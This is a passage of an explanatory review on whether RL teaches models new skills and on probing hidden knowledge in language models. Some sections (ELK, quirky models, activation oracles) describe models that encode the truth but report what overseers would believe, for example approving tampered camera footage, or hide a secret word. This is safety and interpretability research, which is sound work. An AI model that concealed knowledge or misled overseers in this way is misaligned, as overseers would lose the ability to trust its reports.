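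On 80 held-out problems, 16 at each level, the base model solved 14 (17.5%) within 1,024 attempts: ten at the easiest level, three at the next and one at the third. It solved none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts.

It did so by finding shortcuts. Suppose the rules allow ae to become c, and bc to become a. The string bae then becomes bc and finally a. The trained model learned to write bae → a in a single step. It also learned to apply two independent rules at once, as in dffae → bc. Because Abdulsalam and colleagues knew the grammar, they could check that each combined step was valid. Single-rule steps dominated until about iteration 5,000 of training. Combined steps then became more common and overtook them around iteration 12,500. By the end, most of the combined steps were ones the model had found earlier.

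A simpler method, which trains the model to imitate its own successful solutions, improved faster at first and then levelled off. It also produced many shortcuts, but a large share of them broke the rules. The difference comes from what each method does with failures. The reinforcement-learning method, GRPO, samples a group of $G$ answers to the same problem and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If $n$ answers succeed, and a certain kind of step occurs in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures, the total push towards that step is proportional to

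$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

In a group of 16 answers, an invalid shortcut might appear in 2 of the 4 successes and 9 of the 12 failures. Its rate among successes minus its rate among failures is $0.50-0.75=-0.25$, so GRPO makes it rarer. Imitation discards the failures and trains the model to repeat the shortcut, because half of the successes contain it.

If no answer in the group succeeds, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training still helped with problems the base model had never solved. The easiest level supplied 60% of the training problems and the two hardest supplied none, so the model could get rewards on the easier problems. The shortcuts it found there also worked on the harder ones.

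Pretraining still mattered a great deal. When Abdulsalam and colleagues made contractions rarer in the pretraining data, the shortcuts never reliably appeared. In a control, they kept contractions as frequent as in a successful run but made consecutive contractions less common, and the model did about as badly as it did with few contractions. The model needed experience with several reductions in a row during pretraining.

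This is good evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only reweights complete solutions, but the problems are hard only because of the token limit. With more room, the base model might have solved more of them one rule at a time. The experiment also doesn't show that the network gained a new feature, because Abdulsalam and colleagues checked the written steps and did not probe the activations. To write bae → a, the model might compute the intermediate string bc in its hidden layers, or it might have memorised the combined rule as a fixed string.

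Another experiment tested for memorisation in a larger pretrained model, Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logical circuits. Meaningless tokens stood for the logical operations, and the model learned to use them from examples that removed one operation at a time. After this training, the model solved 39 of 40 problems that fit the limit but rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at the four harder levels within 16 attempts, and every solution contained a valid shortcut. The shortcuts also worked with new variable names, so the model hadn't merely memorised strings.

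It even applied one shortcut correctly on 7 of 9 circuits although training had neither demonstrated nor required it:

$$X \lor (Y \oplus Y) \to X$$

Here $\oplus$ means "one or the other but not both", so $Y \oplus Y$ is always false, and "X or false" is X. A language model's pretraining data probably included this rule in ordinary notation, so fine-tuning may have connected the new tokens to something the model had already learned. In that case, the model would have learned a new use for an existing concept.

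### Component skills and complete solutions

Qu argues that the two sides in this debate have studied models in different starting states. To predict what reinforcement learning can do, Qu proposes measuring two things in the model beforehand. One is how often it produces a complete correct solution, estimated by pass@k at the largest affordable $k$. The other is whether it can carry out each step in isolation, when someone tells it which step to take and supplies the earlier results. If $q_j$ is the model's success rate on step $j$, the score for its component skills is

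$$\hat c = \min_j q_j$$

because one unreliable step is enough to spoil the solution.

If both scores are high, training can simply make successful solutions more frequent, and pass@1 should rise much more than pass@k at large $k$. The 29 school problems in the study by Du and colleagues fit this description. If the model has the skills but almost never produces a complete solution, it has to learn to combine the skills. Reinforcement learning can then extend what the model can solve, as long as some attempts succeed. If a skill is missing, reinforcement learning has few successful attempts to reinforce, and the model probably needs examples that teach the skill first.

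Qu tested this on strings of five digits, in a setting adapted from experiments in which Yuan and colleagues (2025) had found that reinforcement learning could teach models new combinations of functions they had learned separately. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. Operation G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry, so 12345 becomes 42345. Each problem requires two to four operations, with both kinds among them. Qu prepared versions of three small models with different supervised training, then gave all of them the same reinforcement learning. The results, in the order Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, were:

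| Supervised training | Accuracy on G alone | Solved within 64 attempts, before reinforcement learning | Solved at the first attempt, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0, 0, 0% | 0, 0, 0% | 0, 0, 0% |
| F, then 300 combined problems | 0, 0, 1% | 3, 2, 9% | 17, 23, 40% |
| F and G | 100, 100, 100% | 0, 0, 0% | 0, 48, 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined problems | 100, 100, 100% | 18, 63, 7% | 45, 98, 31% |
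| F and G, then 300 combined problems | 100, 100, 100% | 89, 99, 53% | 99, 99, 87% |

The middle row shows that having every component skill isn't enough for reinforcement learning to work. All three models could carry out F and G perfectly, but two learned nothing from reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution to reward. A hundred examples of combined problems fixed this.

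Gemma seems to contradict this, since it improved from a score of zero on the test problems. But Qu later checked its training logs and found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Complete solutions were therefore very rare but not out of reach, and a handful among 128,000 samples was apparently enough for training to build on.

The results support the part of the framework about complete solutions better than the part about component skills. In the table, whether a model ever solved a combined problem predicts whether it will improve, and Qu concedes that measuring the separate skills hasn't yet been shown to add anything. The tests also use small models and synthetic tasks whose steps are known in advance. A mathematical problem can have several solutions with different steps, so it isn't obvious which skills to test.

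Testing a skill separately can also fail to detect it in models that already use it. The models in the second row had encountered G only inside combined problems. When Qu tested them on G alone, they almost always failed, yet some of their complete solutions used G correctly.

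## When a model answers wrongly, does it lack the features or fail to use them?

An image classifier that labels a photograph of a duck in a forest "landbird" may never have learned what ducks look like, or it may recognise the duck but give more weight to the trees. Both failures produce the same wrong answer. One way to distinguish these failures is to keep the network's features fixed and change only how its last layer combines them.

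### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, did this with Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water. The network has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images and doesn't match in the other 240.

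They trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of the dataset in which the background matched more or less often. They then measured accuracy on whichever group of test images each network found hardest (for example, waterbirds on land):

| Training images whose background matches | Hardest group, ordinary images | Hardest group, plain grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
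| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The last network was trained without any mismatched images, but it recognised birds about as well as the others when the background was removed. So it had the bird feature and could use it, but on ordinary images the background had more influence on its answer.

A two-feature example shows why changing the last layer can fix this. Let $b$ be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, let $g$ be +1 for a water background and −1 for land, and suppose that the last layer computes

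$$s = 1.0\,b + 1.5\,g$$

and answers "waterbird" if $s$ is positive. A waterbird on land gets $1.0-1.5=-0.5$, so the answer is wrong. If one refits the two weights on images where the background is equally often right and wrong, the weight on $g$ falls towards zero and the same bird gets a score near 1.

Kirichenko and colleagues discarded the last layer of each trained network and fitted a new one on a small set with equal numbers from every group. They left all the earlier layers as they were. Accuracy on the hardest group rose on four datasets, two of images and two of text:

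| Task | Misleading cue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird or waterbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or neither | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

On Waterbirds, this was slightly better than an established method (91.4%) that trains the whole network to do well on its hardest group. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps on typical images.

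The networks in this table were all pretrained on general images or text, which may have supplied the features, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained smaller networks from scratch. Each training image had an easy upper half (the digit 0 or 1) and a harder lower half. When the upper half predicted the answer in every training image, the networks relied on it completely and had 0% accuracy on the hardest group. A linear classifier trained on their last-layer features could still identify the lower half well if it showed digits or clothes, but not if it showed cars and trucks.

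Another test used images whose shape and texture suggest different objects. Retraining the last layer raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on images with altered textures raised it to 81.4%. So retraining the last layer has a limited effect when the earlier layers encode a feature poorly.

### Facts that a model ranks correctly but doesn't state

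A language model can likewise hold a fact and still give the wrong answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge of a fact by taking many candidate answers and forming every pair of a correct and an incorrect one:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score}}{\text{all such pairs}}$$

The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe of its hidden states. If the probe gives a higher $K$ than every score based on the outputs, the model is said to have hidden knowledge.

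They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They trained a linear probe on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. For the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

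| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model writes "BMW" about three quarters of the time, although the probe ranks both correct answers first.

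The probe gave the highest $K$ for all three models and all four kinds of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

A single good probe is enough to show that the hidden states support a correct ranking. But the knowledge is hidden only if no score based on the outputs does as well, and Gekhman and colleagues tried only three such scores. The probe might also use cues in the wording. In the Volvo example, preferring answers that share a word with the question would also get 8/8.

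The practical gain was small too. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

Reinforcement learning can help when a model occasionally gives the right answer. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that it makes the model recall such facts reliably by reinforcing its rare correct answers, so it doesn't work for answers the model never gives.

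In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used a test that needs only a model's answers, so it works on models whose internals are not public. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the passage leading up to each fact. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it there, either by completing the passage or by answering a question placed after it. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions without the passage, two of them in reverse (for example, asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played).

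By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning before answering let models recall 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but couldn't recall directly.

Part of the gap between encoded and known facts comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. A model that passed each test independently 90% of the time would count as encoding 99% of the facts and knowing 66%. The definitions can't explain the whole gap, because the failures were concentrated among rare facts and reversed questions. The models could often pick the right answer to a reversed question from a list, so they had some access to the fact.

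### A correct judgement lost at the last step

Some knowledge that seems hidden is already in the output scores. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where guessing scores 0.5, even for forms of argument absent from its training data.

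The model answers "YES" whenever the margin $m$, the score for "YES" minus the score for "NO", is above zero. If valid conclusions have margins of 8 and 9 and invalid ones have 5 and 6, the margin separates them perfectly, but the model always answers "YES" because all four margins are above zero. Moving the threshold from 0 to 7 would make every answer correct.

The real case was similar. The margins averaged 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold, but they separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.89. Adjusting the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the margin scored 0.980 and the probe 0.989, so nearly everything the probe found was already in the output.

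Villuri and colleagues turn this into a diagnosis for answers that are no better than chance:

| Do the output scores separate right from wrong? | Does a probe? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Miscalibrated: a new threshold should help |
| No | Yes | Concealed: the judgement is readable inside but missing from the output scores |
| No | No | Undetected |

The last case occurred when the same model had to judge where an ant would end up after four to six moves on a grid. The margin scored 0.54 and the probe scored 0.58.

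They also found that a probe can succeed for a mundane reason. When models had to write a conclusion instead of judging one, they often failed by writing fragments, which a reader can see without a probe. Ten visible properties of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness better than a probe did (0.95 against 0.82 in one comparison).

A wrong threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because shifting all the scores for a question by the same amount doesn't change their order. But the results of Villuri and colleagues show that researchers need to compare a probe with the best available way of reading the output.

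### When nobody can check the answer

All these probes relied on labels from people who knew the right answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask what to do when people can't tell which answers are right. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks fine whatever really happened. The model's activations may encode the tampering, and the problem is to get that information out.

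Suppose that the cameras are guarding a diamond. One could train a second network, a reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the training answers for scenes that they can judge correctly. At least two reporters would then get every training question right:

- A direct translator finds the predictor's own feature for the diamond and states its value.
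- A human simulator works out what the cameras will show and answers as a person watching the video would.

The translator and the human simulator both have zero training error, so the training data don't favour either. They differ only when the video misleads people. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a false picture, the translator answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is safe, and the simulator answers "yes". The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers pairs of situations with identical observations, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both. Rewarding reporters whose answers differ doesn't ensure that they are truthful, because differing answers can still be false.

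The problem assumes that the predictor has the feature. *Prizes for ELK proposals* supposes that the predictor's model of the world and a person's model reflect the same reality, and that some mapping connects them. The abstract of a talk by Christiano, which Gerlach posted, gives the reason for expecting this: a network that predicts video may infer the positions and velocities of objects because doing so lowers its error.

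But that reason applies only to things that affect the prediction. If a tampered camera shows the same picture whether or not the diamond is there, the diamond's position can't improve the prediction of that picture. The predictor might still represent the position because it matters for predicting other scenes or sensors. Or it might not, like the networks that predict orbits accurately without representing the force. In that case, even a perfect translator couldn't get the diamond's position from the predictor's features.

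### Models trained to answer one person wrongly

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a version of this problem in which the truth is known. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 models that answer correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and make systematic mistakes when "Bob" is. For example, the models fine-tuned on questions about capitals are trained to treat a region's largest city as its capital when "Bob" is in the prompt, such as Houston for Texas.

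They trained linear probes on prompts with Alice, where the truth and the model's output agree, and applied them to prompts with Bob, where the two can differ. A probe that had learned to predict the output would repeat Bob's mistakes. To measure how far each probe followed the truth instead, they calculated

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

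The floor is the score of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained to give correct answers with Alice. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the probe was trained only on easy questions with Alice and then tested on difficult ones with Bob. It scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, recovering about 75% of the gap.

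Probes on middle layers usually matched the truth, but those on late layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. The results for capitals were uninformative because the models had hardly learned Bob's rule, so there was little gap to recover.

This is good evidence that a model can encode the right answer while it gives a wrong one. But the set-up made that likely, because the fine-tuning that taught the models Bob's mistakes also trained them to answer Alice correctly, so they had to keep whatever features that required. Mallen and colleagues also fine-tuned most of the models with low-rank adapters. When they fine-tuned all the parameters instead, the share recovered in the harder test fell from 76% to 69%.

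### Looking for truth without labels

Burns and colleagues tried to avoid the need for correct answers in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, turns each question into two statements, one that answers it "Yes" and one that answers it "No". A linear probe reads the model's activations on each and outputs the probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that they are true. Since exactly one of the statements is true, the probabilities should add up to 1. Training therefore minimises

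$$\big(p^+ - (1-p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+,\,p^-)^2$$

averaged over all the questions. The first term penalises inconsistency, and the second stops the probe from always answering 0.5. With $p^+=0.9$ and $p^-=0.2$, the loss is $0.01+0.04=0.05$. With both at 0.5, it is 0.25.

The trouble is that truth isn't the only property that satisfies this objective. Farquhar and colleagues prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that arbitrary features can do so as well. Take any property $f$ of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question mentions Texas, and set

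$$p^+ = f, \qquad p^- = 1-f$$

The probe's scores for "Yes" and "No" always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. This "truth" probe would label "Yes" as true for every question about Texas and "No" as true for every other question.

A linear probe can find such a solution only if the activations encode it along a direction, and training tends to find whichever suitable feature is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method first removes the most prominent difference between the two statements, the wording of "Yes" and "No", and then implicitly assumes that the next most prominent difference is truth.

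Mallen and colleagues found that this assumption matters in practice. The probe recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when they trained it only on easy questions with Alice, but only 15% when they trained it on all the questions, which it is supposed to be able to handle because it needs no labels. The probe's one advantage was that it rarely learned to follow the model's output.

### Asking one model about another's activations

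A probe can answer only the question it was trained to answer. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model, called the decoder, to answer open-ended questions about activations. The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. They insert activations from that model's middle layers into the decoder's input and add a question in plain language.

To make the training data, Pan and colleagues gave the studied model an instruction and a question, such as "Be a pirate. What color is the sky?" Another language model then wrote questions and answers about how the studied model would behave. The decoder could often answer correctly by reading the word "pirate" from the activations for the instruction, so they sometimes gave it only the activations for the question about the sky. These still contain some information about the instruction because attention moves information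 between tokens.

On tests such as naming an athlete's sport from activations for the athlete's name, the decoder beat linear probes by 32 percentage points on average. But the decoder is itself a language model, so if the activations only let it identify LeBron James, it can supply "basketball" from its own parameters.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such decoders on more varied data and used them to find information missing from a model's output. One test used models that Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The word didn't appear in the fine-tuning data or the prompt. When asked "What is the secret word?", an oracle could often name it from the model's activations. According to Anthropic's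 account of the work, the oracles matched or beat the best earlier methods on three of four such tests, although they were trained only on activations from the model before the fine-tuning that introduced the secret.

According to the same account, an oracle may infer something that the studied model has not. A model might encode several facts about a user without inferring that the user is Irish, and an oracle could make that inference itself. At worst, the oracle might make up a plausible answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a related problem, text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the text from the activations and answers from the reconstruction.

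Giving the text alone to a copy of the oracle's language model tests for text inversion. If the copy answers equally well, the oracle's success is no evidence of a feature beyond what the text reveals. If fine-tuning introduced the secret, another test is to give the oracle the original model's activations on the same text. The oracle should then be unable to name the secret.

A more demanding test changes the activations but not the text. Replacing "Texas" with "California" in the activations for a question about Dallas should make the oracle report California. If the studied model's answer also changes to "Sacramento", the model uses the feature the oracle reads. If only the oracle's report changes, the feature may be decodable but unused.

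### A procedure for questions like the one about Dallas

Suppose a model wrongly answers 100 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state that contains Lubbock?", each about a different city. The following steps narrow down the cause. **All the numbers in this example are invented.**

1. **Test each fact separately.** Ask which state Lubbock is in and what the capital of Texas is, in several wordings. If the model fails, sample more answers and try a passage that leads up to the fact. For 76 of the questions, the model readily gives both facts. For 10 it gives one of them only with this extra help, and for 14 it never gives one of them.
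2. **Read the output scores.** The model may favour some capitals whatever the question. Subtracting each capital's average score over many other questions puts the right answer first in 12 of the 76 cases, leaving 64.
3. **Probe for the middle step.** Train a probe on other cities to name the state, try several layers and tokens, and apply the usual probe controls. It names the right state in 44 of the 64 cases. The same kind of probe on a network with random parameters gets 8 right, because some names (those starting with "San", for instance) hint at the state.
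4. **Intervene on the middle step.** Write the right state into the activations and see whether the right capital follows. Writing in another state should produce that state's capital and change other answers about the state too. Random changes of the same size should do neither. Writing in the right state corrects 26 of the 44 answers where the probe had found it and 14 of the 20 where it hadn't.
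5. **Fine-tune on a few examples.** Train the model on 50 such questions about other cities, then ask the original 100 again. Do the same with a randomly initialised network of the same design. The pretrained model now gets 55 right and the random one gets 2.

The results lead to these verdicts:

| Result | Failures | Verdict | Correct after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never gives one of the facts | 14 | The fact is probably missing | 1 |
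| It gives a fact only with extra help | 10 | It has the fact but can't recall it reliably | 4 |
| Adjusted output scores pick the right capital | 12 | It finds the answer but loses it at the output | 11 |
| The state is decodable, and writing it in more strongly helps | 26 | The state is present but has too little influence | 22 |
| The state is decodable, but writing it in doesn't help | 18 | There is no evidence that the model uses it here | 7 |
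| The state isn't decodable, but writing it in helps | 14 | The second step works, and the first probably failed on this question | 9 |
| The state isn't decodable, and writing it in doesn't help | 6 | Undecided | 1 |

The verdicts are more reliable for groups of questions than for single questions. If name cues alone can give the probe 8 correct states out of 64, some of its 44 successes may also come from those cues.

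Fine-tuning provides evidence that the earlier steps can't. The 50 training questions contain no information about which state Lubbock is in, so if the model answers correctly afterwards, it must have either already had that fact or inferred it from a clue such as the name. Fine-tuning corrected 9 of the answers for the 14 cities where the probe found no state but writing one in helped. The model could already name these cities' states when asked directly, so it probably learned to retrieve them in time for the second step.

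The random network's results show that the 50 examples and the clues in the names aren't enough by themselves. But it is a weak control because it also hasn't learned English. A model pretrained on the same text without any statements about these cities' states would be a better control, but would take much more compute. Testing the fine-tuned model on invented cities would take little compute, and it should do no better than chance on them.

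If fine-tuning doesn't help, the model may still have the features, so the conclusion depends on the results of the earlier steps. Fifty examples may be too few for the model to learn to connect a feature to the answer, or the training settings may be wrong. The experiments on component skills and complete solutions also showed that a model can have every skill a task needs and still fail to learn to combine them.

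### Why a negative result never proves absence

A single suitable probe, prompt or intervention can show that a feature is present, but proving that it is absent would require ruling out every layer, token, wording and readout method. In *Inside-Out*, a probe ranked the right answer to a question first even though the model had given 1,000 wrong answers, which had seemed strong evidence that it lacked the fact. The first linear probes of Othello-GPT likewise missed its linear representation of the board.

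Whether a feature counts as absent also depends on which probes are allowed. A powerful enough probe that encodes American geography could work out "Texas" from almost any transformer's hidden states, so "the model lacks the feature" can only mean that probes of a stated kind don't find it.

If a probe doesn't find a feature, that is still evidence that the feature is absent, and we can estimate how strong the evidence is. Suppose the probe finds the feature in 90% of the questions that the model answers correctly by using it. If the same rate holds for the questions it gets wrong, the probe would find nothing 10% of the time when the feature is present, and nearly always when it is absent. A negative result would then multiply the odds of absence by about ten. The true factor is probably smaller, because the feature may well be weaker when the model fails.

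Training data can provide another kind of evidence. *LUMOS* (2026) points out that tests of a model's knowledge, whether they use its answers or its activations, rarely check what the model saw in training. If no training document said where Lubbock is, we would have good reason to think the model never learned its location, though it might have inferred it from documents that describe Lubbock as a short drive from other Texan towns.
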